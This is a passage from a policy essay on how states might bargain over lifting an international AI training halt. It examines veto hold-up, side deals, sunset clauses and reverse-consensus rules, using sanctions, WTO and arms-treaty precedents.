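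This was only one occasion, and Beijing had other reasons for restraint. Xi wants stable relations with Washington before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and he gave up almost nothing by making general statements about human control. It is also easy to read too much into the timing of the minerals decision. It came just after Trump pressed Nvidia to bring back Huang, who had resigned earlier in the month and favours selling chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China might have announced the extension early as a message to Trump, though it had probably planned the extension before Huang's return. The Straits Times found no evidence that the two events were connected.

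## Would states do this with an AI halt? The argument premise by premise

China seems not to have used AI safety as leverage over chip controls in November 2026, but it had no halt to keep in place. If a halt existed, a state would have both the means and a motive to sell its consent to ending it, provided that five premises were true:

1. At least one state can block the lifting decision.
2. The halt costs some states more than others.
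3. The blocking state values the concession it wants more than it values resuming sooner.
4. The other states cannot leave the halt cheaply.
5. Linking the two issues brings little punishment.

No halt treaty exists, so the evidence for each premise comes from draft texts, bargaining theory and disputes about other things.

### Who could block, and who would be in a hurry

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each block an increase in the training cap. Other states could gain the same power by joining the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues expect that it might admit countries with particular leverage over AI development, but they would keep it small because an agreement is easier to change when few parties have to consent.

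A halt treaty with no rule for lifting the halt would give many more states the power to keep it in place. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets the parties end a treaty at any time if all of them consent. If the halt treaty had 150 members, any one of those governments could block its end, and most of them would have no leading AI companies to hold back. Drafters can avoid this by writing a different rule, such as the majority vote for raising the cap in the If Anyone Builds It draft.

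It is harder to say which state would be keener to resume. If two states lost equally from the halt and were equally patient, neither could expect concessions from the other in return for agreeing to lift it. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which suggests that the United States would lose more. But that lead would probably fade during a long halt, because Chinese developers could catch up to the cap and American ones could not go past it. By the time states discussed lifting the halt, the number of chips each country had would probably matter more than which had once led in models. The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets companies go on running existing models, so data centres could still earn money. One country would probably be keener to resume than the other, but nobody can say now which one or by how much.

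This uncertainty could itself cause delay, since each government might hold out to prove that it was losing little. Fearon (1998) gets this result in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, using a model in which two states each wait for the other to give in.

### A state that blocks a halt is halted too

The most serious objection to the whole argument is that blocking the end of an AI halt also hurts the state that blocks it. The United States could keep sanctions on Iraq for twelve years while its own economy and armed forces carried on much as before. A government that refused to raise a training cap would hold back its own companies and deny its own people any medicines or economic growth that better AI would have brought. In the earlier bargaining example, a state that badly wanted the halt to end could not credibly hold out for a small tariff cut. If most states were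 in that position, the record of sanctions would be weak evidence of how a halt would end.

But as the same example showed, a state that is behind may be content with the halt. It can use the time to buy chips, train engineers and build power stations. This advantage would shrink as the state caught up, so a state that was behind when the halt began might be as eager as any other to resume ten years later.

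A state can also be too far behind in AI to accept tariff concessions in exchange for agreeing to end the halt. Fearon describes a government that rejects a profitable agreement because it fears its partner will grow strong enough to coerce it later. Compensation now does not remove that fear, because the partner cannot commit to not using its future strength. A government with this fear about resumption would want something that narrowed the gap, such as chips or access to its rival's models. The state most likely to trade its consent for unrelated concessions is therefore one that is only somewhat behind, since it is in no hurry to resume and does not greatly fear what would follow.

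States have accepted heavy costs before to outlast a rival. In June 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", and argued that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that the Eisenhower administration knew the arms race was expensive but expected Moscow to back down first. He also cites Russia and Japan, which have forgone trade, investment and aid because of their dispute over the Kuril Islands. But these governments were holding out over military power and territory, which are worth much more to a country than a car tariff.

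The objection is also weaker when the delay is short. France delayed the end of the sanctions on Libya for at most four weeks. A government that has already waited six years to train larger models can easily wait another month, and if its rival is in a hurry, a month may be enough to win a concession.

The people who would lose from a longer halt may also differ from those who would gain from the concession. Suppose a country's car industry employs a million voters and its AI companies employ ten thousand engineers, many of whom found other work during the halt. Its government might choose lower car tariffs over earlier resumption, even if resumption were worth more to the country as a whole.

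Finally, a state that was secretly training above the cap would not be halted. Scher and colleagues count covert state projects among the main threats to their agreement. A cheating government would want everyone else to stay bound for as long as possible, and a demand about tariffs that its rival was sure to refuse could help it hide the reason.

### Leaving the halt

A blocker's leverage also depends on whether its rival can simply leave the halt. The two works with the most detailed withdrawal terms differ greatly on them.

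| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Grounds | Extraordinary events that jeopardise the country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| The leaver's AI chips | It gives up every large cluster or makes it permanently inoperable | It keeps them |
| After leaving | Other states may sabotage, seize or attack its AI hardware | Mainly a damaged reputation |

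Under the draft agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, withdrawal would be nearly useless to a state that wanted to train AI above the agreement's limits. The state would have to surrender any cluster more powerful than sixteen H100 chips, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. If it trained anyway, other states could take "protective actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort against attempts to build superintelligence, but the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits has that aim. If one state blocked an increase in the limits because of a tariff dispute, and its rival withdrew and began a training run that every scientist thought safe, the first state could still claim a legal right to attack.

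The United States or China might ignore these terms, since nobody could easily make either hand over its chips. But whichever did so would have to worry about how the other would respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a possible future with no halt treaty, in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Barnett and Scher think this works only while countries can see one another's projects clearly. After years of inspections under a halt, the United States and China probably could.

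Finke would make leaving much easier. He imagines that a country outside the treaty acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so he sets a four-month notice period to let members leave in time to stay ahead. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites. He also assumes that no state can physically shut down another's AI chips. Under these terms, a blocker would have about four months before its rival could train without permission. It could still ask for something, but would have to ask for less and settle sooner.

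Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, as under many arms treaties, a state that wants to withdraw decides for itself what counts as an extraordinary event, so it could cite a dispute over tariffs. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because of threats from terrorists and "rogue" states, which were not the treaty's concern when it was signed in 1972. A government could similarly argue that it was an extraordinary event for a rival to hold its AI industry hostage. It would have more trouble justifying withdrawal under the general law of treaties. The Vienna Convention lets a state leave after a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, and everyone who signs a halt foresees that AI may one day be safe to train.

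Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. This makes sense for safety, because members would then have no outside rival to worry about. But a blocker would then have the most power when the halt covered every capable country, because no member could lawfully leave.

### What linking would cost the blocker

Finke expects great powers to comply with a halt mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation is a weaker restraint on a state that blocks a higher cap, because voting against the increase does not break the agreement. Other governments might deny that state a veto in future treaties, but they could hardly do so to the United States or China on AI, because an agreement without either country would achieve little.

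Blame for a deadlock can still harm a government politically. Fearon cites a history of the 1960s trade talks, which found that the political damage from seeming to cause a failure grew as the talks dragged on. Russia attracted such blame in March 2022 and dropped the wider part of its demand over Iran within ten days. A government that presented its demand as a doubt about safety would attract less blame, and might win praise for its caution.

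Retaliation is probably a stronger deterrent between Washington and Beijing. Each can answer a demand about tariffs with new tariffs or export controls, as both did in 2025. The treaty would add little deterrence. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member can complain about how another is carrying out the agreement, and the council can call for sanctions. But the council acts by consensus, so a state blocking the end of the halt could veto sanctions against itself.

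The other state might instead retaliate inside the treaty. The council also needs consensus to order a challenge inspection, a visit at 24 hours' notice to a site where inspectors suspect secret training. A government angry about a blocked increase could refuse to approve inspections until the increase was allowed. A dispute about cars would then have damaged the system for catching dangerous training, which would be worse than the original delay.

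Repeated dealings restrain some states more than others. If a treaty raises the cap in steps and both states want each step, a government that demands concessions for its vote this year can expect its rival to do the same next year, and both may decide to stop making such demands. But a state that is content with the present cap doesn't need its rival's vote to raise it, so the threat of future vetoes would do little to restrain it, although it would still have to consider its other dealings with the rival.

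All five premises are therefore most likely to hold for a state that is somewhat behind in AI, has a veto under a treaty that is hard to leave, and wants something its rival can grant in a few weeks. At the end of 2026, this describes China better than the United States, though it would describe the United States if Chinese companies took the lead. The premises are much less likely to all hold for the leading state, or for a demand so large that winning it would take years.

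### The case for linkage

Many people who study negotiation think linkage is useful, although the argument so far has treated it as something to fear. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, concede that most of the well-known cases came from countries trying to extend their bargaining or veto power from one issue to others. Demanding tariff cuts in return for ending a halt would be this kind of linkage. But they argue that linkage can also help governments complete more agreements that benefit everyone, by letting them trade across issues.

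Suppose, with invented numbers, that state A would gain 5 from a halt and state B would lose 2, because B fears AI less. A would lose 1 from a tariff agreement and B would gain 4. B would reject the halt on its own, and A would reject the tariff agreement on its own. Linking the two makes the halt possible, because A gains 4 overall and B gains 2 if they sign both.

Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, is more guarded. He found that adding an issue can create or widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, but it can also eliminate that range or let the stronger side take more without giving anything back. Adding tariffs to talks on a halt might make a deal possible, while adding the status of Taiwan might prevent one if neither government could give way on it. Extra issues also make talks more complicated and require more information. Carraro and Marchiori (2004),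 in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that even early advocates of linkage recognised these drawbacks.

Linkage can also help a government overcome opposition at home. Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, explains that it gives new groups a reason to lobby. Farmers will fight an agreement that only opens their market to imports, but if the same agreement helps manufacturers sell abroad, the manufacturers will lobby for it. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, tested this on American farm trade talks with Japan and the EU between 1970 and 1999, and found that formal links to other issues helped to open farm markets. International institutions helped by making the link believable. If a halt treaty were linked to lower tariffs, car makers who stood to gain from them might lobby for the treaty even if AI companies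 opposed it.

The best evidence that linkage makes agreement more likely comes from military alliances. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) uses data on failed as well as successful alliance talks in Europe, because a study of completed treaties alone cannot show whether linkage makes agreement more likely. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast 2013) found that an offer of trade cooperation made agreement more likely and the alliance more credible between 1860 and 1945. Such offers had no positive effect on talks between 1815 and 1859, so linkage does not help in every period, even with the same kind of treaty.

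In *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?*, Poast (2013) measured credibility by looking at buffer states, which lie between two countries that are or recently were at war. He calls them a hard case because they are so likely to be invaded that they struggle to keep allies committed. If trade provisions help even there, they might also help hold a halt together, since a state that would lose its tariff cuts by training AI in secret has one more reason not to do it.

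### Side deals before signing and after

These studies examine how states enter agreements, and their results do not carry over easily to ending one. Before a halt begins, a side deal can bring in a country that would otherwise go on training, which makes everyone safer. When the halt is ready to end and both states would gain from resuming, they already have a deal that suits both, so an added demand can only change how they divide the gains or delay them.

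Defenders of linkage have a point when the state that is behind would lose from resumption, because a tariff cut may then make lifting the halt possible. In Kenneth Oye's terms, this is exchange rather than extortion. A ban on all side deals at the end of a halt would prevent these trades as well as the abusive ones.

A side deal made at the start of a halt can also make the halt harder to end. Tariff cuts that reward a country for complying make the treaty more credible, but if they last only as long as the halt, they also give that country a reason to prolong it. It would be safer to make the cuts depend on compliance but let them continue after the halt has properly ended.

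Fearon gives a reason to expect that settling every concession before signing would be slow. States have more reason to bargain hard over terms that will last. Scholars had generally thought that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. Fearon agreed that this makes an agreement easier to enforce.

In his model, two states must choose between two possible agreements, one better for each, and neither gets anything until one of them gives in. The yearly benefits of cooperation add up to 1. Let *d* be the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deals, *r* the rate at which both states discount the future, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> what each loses per year without an agreement. If neither gives in at once, the average wait is:

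*d* / [*r* (1 + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub> − *d*)]

In Fearon's example, *d* is 1, each state loses 5 a year while they argue, and both discount the future by 10 per cent a year. The average wait is one year, and the chance of agreement within that year is 63 per cent. If they discounted the future by only 2 per cent a year, the average wait would be five years and the chance of agreement in the first year would be 18 per cent. A low discount rate makes the better deal worth more in total, because its advantages count for longer. It also makes each year of waiting matter less.

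Trade talks have sometimes followed this pattern. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several such deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that both sides bargained so hard because they expected the agreement to bind them.

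A halt treaty of unlimited duration would invite the same behaviour. Each government would know that a veto over lifting the halt might be very valuable in twenty years, and would fight to get one or to deny one to its rival. Better inspections could make the fight harder, since governments have little reason to bargain seriously over a treaty that nobody can enforce. While they bargained, their companies would still be training larger models. If the danger is as great as supporters of a halt believe, a year's delay in signing could be far worse than a year's delay in lifting the halt once AI is safe, when the main loss would be the benefits of AI.

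Fearon's model allows only two agreements, and he admits that theory gives no clear answer when the parties can split the difference. He also found it hard to measure how much governments discount the future, so his evidence is a set of broad comparisons, such as between the long deadlocks over borders and the quick deals on currencies. Fear of AI could also make leaders hurry, which in the model corresponds to great harm from having no agreement. The model is still a good reason to doubt that moving every side deal to the start would solve the problem of hold-up, because some of the hold-up would just happen earlier, at a more dangerous time.

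### Paying a doubtful state to agree

A veto over lifting the halt exists partly so that one worried government can stop the others from resuming too soon. If that government will trade its vote for something else, the halt may end while the danger remains. Bargaining over unrelated demands can therefore end a halt too early, as well as prolong it through hold-up.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that resumption is worth 20 to state A, but state B's scientists think it carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster. The harm from the disaster would be 500 to A, 500 to B and 4,000 to the rest of the world. A offers B a trade concession worth 6.

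| | Gain from resuming | Expected loss from disaster | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | −5 | −6 | +9 |
| B | 0 | −5 | +6 | +1 |
| Rest of the world | 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |

Both governments are better off if B consents, but everyone together is worse off by 30. B does nothing dishonest by consenting. It weighs a small risk to its own people against a real benefit to them, as governments usually do. But its veto was also protecting billions of people who have no vote, and A does not have to compensate them.

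Something like this may have happened in 2025, if Lutnick was right that the United States let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for magnets.

If every council member has a veto, ending the halt early is harder because a government in a hurry must win over every doubter, but every member can also demand something in return for its consent. The majority rule in the *If Anyone Builds It* draft avoids that second problem, but a government that already had seven of the fifteen votes for raising the cap would need to offer concessions to only one more member.

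Ending a halt too early is probably worse than ending it too late, because the mistake may be impossible to correct. If a state blocks an increase for six months over tariffs, the council can still raise the cap in the seventh. If the council raises it too soon and someone trains a system that nobody can control, lowering the cap again does not remove the system. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about when a halt should start. But prolonging the halt is also dangerous, because each extra year gives a secret project more time to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders may one day have to weigh that risk against the risk of ending the agreement.

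Concessions could also make it harder to tell when a government is really worried. Once one state has received a trade deal for setting aside its doubts, others have a reason to claim doubts too. Governments that wanted to resume would then tend to treat any objection as the start of a negotiation, and might respond to a genuine warning from another country's scientists by asking what that country wanted in return for dropping it.

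## Expiry dates and reversed voting rules

A state can demand concessions in return for its consent to end a halt because the halt continues until the parties agree to end it. Drafters could write the treaty so that disagreement ends the halt. A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless the parties renew it. Under reverse consensus, each proposal, including one to end the halt, takes effect unless every member agrees to reject it. Governments have tried both in sanctions, trade disputes and arms treaties. These rules have usually stopped a single government from keeping a measure in force, but they have given leverage to other governments.

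### Time limits and who gains from them

The UN Security Council began to put time limits on new sanctions around 2000, partly because of the deadlock over Iraq. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, cites the one-year sanctions the Council imposed in 2001 on Liberia, whose government was arming rebels in Sierra Leone. The Council was to consider Liberia's compliance before extending them, though Galbraith finds it unclear whether anyone could enforce such a standard. The Council kept sanctions on Liberia for years and added a timber ban in 2003. In June 2006, after Liberia had elected a new president, the Council let the timber ban lapse but warned that it would restore the ban unless Liberia soon passed a forestry law. Liberia passed one that autumn. No permanent member could have extended the ban alone, because an extension needed nine votes and no veto.

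In an AI halt, a sunset clause would take leverage away from a state that blocks a safe resumption and give it to any state that minds expiry less than the others do. Suppose a halt is about to expire while larger training runs are still dangerous. Compared with renewal, expiry would be worth 5 to state A, which would take the lead, and minus 20 to state B, so renewal would save them 15 in total. If they split that saving equally, A must end up with 12.5, which is the 5 it would get from expiry plus 7.5. B therefore has to make concessions worth 12.5 to A to renew the halt. If the halt had continued by default, B could have kept it without conceding anything.

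A can demand payment for its vote even if expiry would hurt A too. If expiry would be worth minus 5 to A and still minus 20 to B, equal division has B pay A 7.5, because B has more to lose. The formula is the same as in the first bargaining example, and the default only determines which state pays.

An expiry date also makes bluffing more dangerous. If two governments fail to agree on lifting a halt, the halt stays in place and they can try again a month later. But if they fail to renew a halt before it expires, larger training runs become legal.

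### Renewal bargaining in practice

The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia lapse every six months unless all 27 members renew them. In January 2025 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, threatened to let them expire at the end of the month. Ukraine had just stopped carrying Russian gas to central Europe, and he wanted the EU to help restore the supply. Hungary dropped the threat four days before the deadline, after the European Commission promised in a statement to pursue Hungary's concerns about energy.

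In March Hungary held up the renewal of a separate list of more than 2,400 people and organisations whose assets the EU had frozen, because it wanted several names removed. The day before the list expired, the EU agreed to drop four living people, including a fertiliser billionaire and Russia's sports minister, and renewed the rest. Neither the gas nor the four names had much to do with whether Russia was still fighting in Ukraine.

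Hungary obtained little each time, probably because angering 26 other governments would have hurt it badly. The EU still disliked the risk, so in December 2025 it returned to an open-ended measure to avoid bargaining over renewals. It took about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets out of the six-month cycle and froze them indefinitely, using emergency powers that required only a large majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the move.

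Russia did better in the Security Council. In 2014 the Council let the UN bring aid into rebel-held parts of Syria from neighbouring countries without the government's consent. This was a permission, not a ban, but it too expired unless the Council renewed it. Russia, the Syrian government's main ally, would have been content to see it expire.

| Decision | Border crossings allowed | Length |
|---|---|---|
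| July 2014 | 4 | 180 days |
| January 2020 | 2 | 6 months |
| July 2020 | 1 | 12 months |
| July 2022 | 1 | 6 months |
| July 2023 | 0 | No renewal |

Russia used the deadlines to reduce the number of crossings, and later to get more support for rebuilding projects and for aid sent through government territory. In July 2023 it vetoed a nine-month renewal, its own six-month proposal failed, and the permission lapsed. Syria's government then offered to let aid through on its own terms, but convoys through the main crossing didn't resume until September.

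Most of Russia's demands concerned the aid, so they were more closely related to the measure than Hungary's. Russia's stronger position fits the bargaining model, because Hungary would have suffered politically if the sanctions had expired, while Russia lost almost nothing when the crossings closed. In an AI halt with a sunset clause, a state that was confident of winning a race and not very afraid of the danger would be in Russia's position.

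### A five-year halt

Finke recommends a halt that ends after five years. During that time, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the halt, subject to the parties' approval. If they could not agree on conditions within five years, they could agree to extend the halt for two more years or let it end. He wants the parties to approve the conditions because some will fear AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that were too lax or too strict. If unanimity looked unlikely, a chosen group of the parties could decide.

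The recommendation has no rule for cases where some parties want an extension and others refuse. The halt would presumably end when its five-year term ran out. A state eager to resume could therefore reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and be free to train. It could also trade its vote for the extension for concessions. The recommendation does not provide for a second extension if the conditions are still unsettled two years later.

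A fixed date has obvious attractions. Finke grades it high on verifiability, since everyone can see that five years have passed, and high on precedent. He grades it low on accuracy, because the date reveals nothing about whether AI has become safe. He also records two objections:

- If developers are confident that the parties will not renew the halt, they can spend its last years preparing for larger training runs. The parties might have to restrict the preparations too, which would make the halt harder to enforce.
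- Companies and other interested groups would know exactly when to put pressure on governments.

The Washington Naval Treaty illustrates the objection about preparation. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons, and any party could end it by giving two years' notice once a minimum term had run. Japan gave notice in December 1934. It wanted a navy as large as those of Britain and the United States, but they refused, and the treaty ended two years later. By then Japan had been designing the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the permitted size, and it began building the ship in 1937. An AI developer could similarly buy chips and plan a run of 10²⁶ operations while the cap was still 10²⁴, then start it on the first legal day. The largest training run would grow a hundredfold at once, with no intermediate runs to reveal a problem.

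The history of New START, a 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, raises doubts about the two-year extension as well. The treaty had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted a freeze on all warheads in return for extending it, and the two governments did not agree. President Biden took office shortly before the treaty was due to expire and extended it for the full five years without that condition. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 without the two governments having used the extra time to agree on a replacement.

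One argument for the timetable is that five years may be long enough for researchers to learn a good deal about what makes AI safe. Finke also thinks that watching a halt in operation would help people write better conditions. A government may be more willing to join if it knows that it is not giving up AI indefinitely. But the parties could get these benefits without making expiry the default. They could promise to review the halt after five years and still require a decision to end it, though that would bring back the reverse veto.

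### Ending a measure without a veto

To remedy the reverse veto, David Caron proposed in 1993 that the Security Council write into a resolution the procedure for ending it. According to Galbraith, Caron had in mind a vote by a large majority of the Council, which no permanent member could veto. Caron expected this to make resolutions easier to pass, since doubtful members would worry less about being stuck with them, and to give the ten elected members more influence.

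Nobody knows how well this would work, because the Council had not tried it by the time of Galbraith's study. One reason it had not is that all five permanent members would have to give up a power they value. A government that wants a measure badly enough might accept such a rule to get it passed. In the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, the rule would make no difference at first, because the council starts with two members and a majority would require both.

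Galbraith examines a broader group of clauses, called trigger terminations, which let someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Each clause specifies who can trigger the termination, what standard they must apply, and how long the measure continues afterwards. In 1999, for example, the Council decided to end certain sanctions on the Taliban once the UN Secretary-General reported that the Taliban had handed over Osama bin Laden, which they never did.

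An earlier clause did end a measure. In November 1995 the Council decided that its arms embargo on the former Yugoslavia would be lifted in stages after the Secretary-General reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed the Dayton peace agreement. The whole embargo would stay for the first 90 days after the report. For the next 90 days it would cover only heavy weapons, mines and military aircraft, and then it would end unless the Council decided otherwise. It was over by the following June, without another vote. The clause worked partly because anyone could check whether the three governments had signed.

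The legal scholar Danesh Sarooshi argues that the Council may not delegate the decision that a threat to peace has ended. Galbraith replies that this is a more modest power than deciding that a threat exists, because it can only stop extraordinary measures. Sarooshi's objection would not apply to states drafting a new AI treaty, since they could delegate whatever they liked. But Galbraith's reply is weaker for AI, where ending a halt too soon could do far more harm than starting one unnecessarily.

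A trigger also gives its holder bargaining power. Galbraith counts this as an advantage, since countries carrying out a resolution would listen to anyone who could end it. In an AI halt, a state that could end the agreement at will could ask for tariff cuts at any time, whereas under a sunset clause it would have to wait for the renewal date.

### Approval unless everyone objects

Trade disputes provide the longest record of reverse consensus. Until 1995, a trade panel's ruling took effect only if every member accepted it, including the country that had lost. The European Community blocked two rulings against its banana import rules this way, in 1993 and 1994. The WTO, which began work in 1995, reversed the procedure. Its members now adopt a panel's ruling within 60 days unless one side appeals or all of them agree to reject it. No ruling has ever been rejected this way, because the winner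 would have to agree to reject a ruling in its own favor.

In 1997 the members adopted a new ruling against the European banana rules. Under reverse consensus the Europeans could no longer block it, but they did not comply for years, and the United States put punitive tariffs on $191 million of European goods. The two sides reached a settlement in 2009. Noncompliance is less of a problem for an AI halt. If the cap were raised, other states would be free to train, and a state that had opposed the change would have nothing to carry out.

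The WTO's weak point turned out to be the appointment of its appeal judges. A single government could no longer block a ruling, but it could still block an appointment, because appointments require ordinary consensus. The United States did so, complaining that the judges were exceeding their powers. By December 2019 too few judges were left to hear a case, so a losing government could keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing it. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case the EU had brought against its ban on nickel ore exports.

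### The terrorism list

The Security Council used reverse consensus for people on its al-Qaeda sanctions list, whose assets governments must freeze. Its sanctions committee originally removed a name only if all fifteen Council members agreed. In 2009, after a European court struck down the EU's version of the sanctions for violating basic rights, the Council created an Ombudsperson to review requests for removal.

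The UN Security Council strengthened the Ombudsperson's office in 2011. When the Ombudsperson recommends removing someone from the sanctions list, the sanctions end 60 days later unless the committee decides by consensus to keep them (Tzanakopoulos 2013, *Falling Short*). One member told the Council on the day of the change that the committee now needed consensus to keep such a person listed.

The permanent members made sure that they could still block a name's removal. Any committee member can ask for a case to go to the full Council, where one veto keeps the name on the list. According to *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law* (2022), Russia also demanded a concession for accepting the new rule. It had proposed most of the Taliban names and did not want the Ombudsperson to review them, so the Council moved them to a separate list outside the office's authority.

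The rule has nevertheless worked better than its text suggests. *Alternatives to Adjudication in International Law* found that the Ombudsperson had recommended removal in 63 of 86 cases brought by individuals and in all six brought by organisations. The committee had overruled none of these recommendations. By September 2024, the Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) had counted 71 successful requests and 31 unsuccessful ones.

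The voting rule decided the case of Saad al-Faqih, a Saudi dissident. Saudi Arabia lobbied hard to keep him on the list, including by telephoning the British prime minister. Twelve of the fifteen committee members, including all five permanent members, voted to keep him. Many did so to avoid offending an important ally, not because they thought he belonged there. Germany, South Africa and Guatemala refused, so his name came off. No permanent member took the case to the Council for a veto, partly because American officials persuaded others that doing so would destroy the process.

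This outcome is close to what the drafter of an AI treaty would want. Most of the members voted for reasons unrelated to terrorism, and an independent finding stood despite their votes. But another case showed a way around the rule. The committee removed Ali Ahmed Nur Jim'ale, a Somali businessman, from its list and immediately put him on the Somalia sanctions list for the same alleged conduct. A state that lost a vote on the training cap could likewise turn to export controls on chips.

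Governments can also weaken the Ombudsperson's office. The post was vacant for almost a year from August 2017, apparently because the permanent members found it hard to agree on a successor, and the office could make no decisions in that time. Its mandate also expires. Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734* records an extension to June 2027, and one veto could prevent another extension.

In 2012 the UN human rights expert Ben Emmerson recommended a time limit on every listing, according to the Charity & Security Network. If renewals had needed consensus, any one committee member could have unfrozen a real terrorist's money by refusing to renew. Under the Ombudsperson rule, the default changes only after someone independent has examined the evidence, which makes the rule a much better model for a halt than an expiry date. The cap would stay unchanged until a technical body found that the conditions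 for relaxing it had been met, and would then rise unless the council stopped it.

Requiring unanimity to stop it would be reckless, though. In the al-Faqih case, three members out of fifteen prevailed over the other twelve, and one would have been enough. Suppose the technical body recommends a higher cap and alarming evidence appears during the 60 days. Fourteen governments want to wait, but one has a huge training run ready and votes to go ahead. Under strict reverse consensus, the cap rises. Governments can relist someone the committee wrongly removed from the terrorism list, but they may be unable to recover control of an AI system.

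### Restrictions that one state can restore

The Iran deal used an automatic rule in both directions. Under resolution 2231, the Council lifted its nuclear sanctions without a further vote once the International Atomic Energy Agency had verified certain steps by Iran. To restore them, as Galbraith describes the procedure:

1. A state that was party to the deal told the Council that it believed another had seriously failed to keep its commitments. Under the deal itself, it was supposed to spend up to 35 days on dispute talks first.
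2. The Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief.
3. If it did not, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions returned.

UN News (2025) adds that the Council's president had to put a draft resolution to a vote within those 30 days. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing it, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to prevent this.

The first attempt to use this procedure failed. In August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to restore the sanctions. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members answered that it was no longer a party and had no right to do so, and the Council's president took no action. Even when a rule lets one state act alone, it still depends on other states accepting that the state is entitled to use it.

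Britain, France and Germany used the procedure successfully in 2025. The United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK* reports that a draft to continue the relief got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, on September 19. A week later, a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the relief failed by the same margin, with only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia in favour, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned without anyone needing a veto.

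The default still mattered. The nine members who opposed the relief had just enough votes to pass a resolution, but if the vote had been on new sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed them.

Russia told the Council that there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for restoring the sanctions, and Iran called the step unlawful. Ten years earlier, Galbraith had foreseen such a dispute, arguing that if the complaining state plainly lacked an honest belief that the deal had been broken, others could argue that the sanctions relief was still in force. States can therefore disagree about whether a legal result is valid even when an automatic rule produces it.

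States could be more willing to lift the cap in an AI halt if they had the power to restore it. American officials feared that the UN Security Council would never reimpose sanctions on Iraq once it had ended them. A worried state B might agree to a higher cap if it could bring back the old one within 30 days. It would then have less reason to demand a payment for the risk, and refusing would look more suspicious.

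But B could also threaten to restore the cap unless it got a tariff cut. Galbraith thinks that the Iran procedure came close to replacing the reverse veto with an ordinary veto that lasts after a resolution has passed. The ordinary veto might give B even more leverage, because A's companies would by then have spent billions on data centres for larger runs, and B could make those centres idle with 30 days' notice. Requiring evidence of a new danger would limit such threats, but resolution 2231 required only that a state "believes" there has been significant non-performance.

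### How automatic should lifting be?

Lifting a halt automatically prevents delay but increases the chance that the halt ends while the danger remains. In the first bargaining example, the two states together gained 12 a month from resuming. Suppose that a consent rule would delay a safe resumption by six months, losing them 72, and that resuming too soon would do harm worth 7,200. Automatic lifting is then better only if it raises the chance of resuming too soon by less than 1 percentage point. The payments that B extracts from A don't affect this comparison, because B gains what A loses.

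People who think AI could kill everyone would put the harm far above 7,200 and accept years of delay to avoid it, while people who expect AI to cure diseases would put the loss from each month's delay far above 12. Delay is also dangerous because a secret project may be running. Even so, a plain sunset clause looks like a poor choice on most of these assumptions, because it ends the halt even if no one has found it safe to resume, and one government can refuse to renew it.

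Raising the cap in steps would reduce the harm from a mistake. Each step could take effect automatically after a finding that the last one had caused no serious trouble, much as the Yugoslav arms embargo ended in stages. A tenfold step would allow only about the same gain as two years of algorithmic progress under an unchanged cap, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite. Steps work less well if danger appears suddenly at some scale, because the harmful step may look just like the harmless ones before it.

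The parties could also allow short extensions for stated reasons. In July 2021 the Security Council renewed the Syrian aid crossing for six months, with another six to follow once the Secretary-General had issued a report on the operation. The second period began in January 2022 without a vote, which spared the Council one round of bargaining. A halt could use the same idea to limit objections:

- After the technical body's finding, the cap rises in 60 days unless a member objects and gives a reason that concerns the danger.
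- One member's objection delays the increase by three months, while the technical body publishes an answer.
- A second delay needs a third of the members, and any further delay needs a majority.

This is a sketch, and the numbers could differ. In the first bargaining example, A paid B 4 a month. At that rate, B could extract 12 for giving up a three-month delay, compared with 240 if it could hold up resumption for five years. A state with real evidence would have three months to convince others, and the halt would stay in place if it succeeded.

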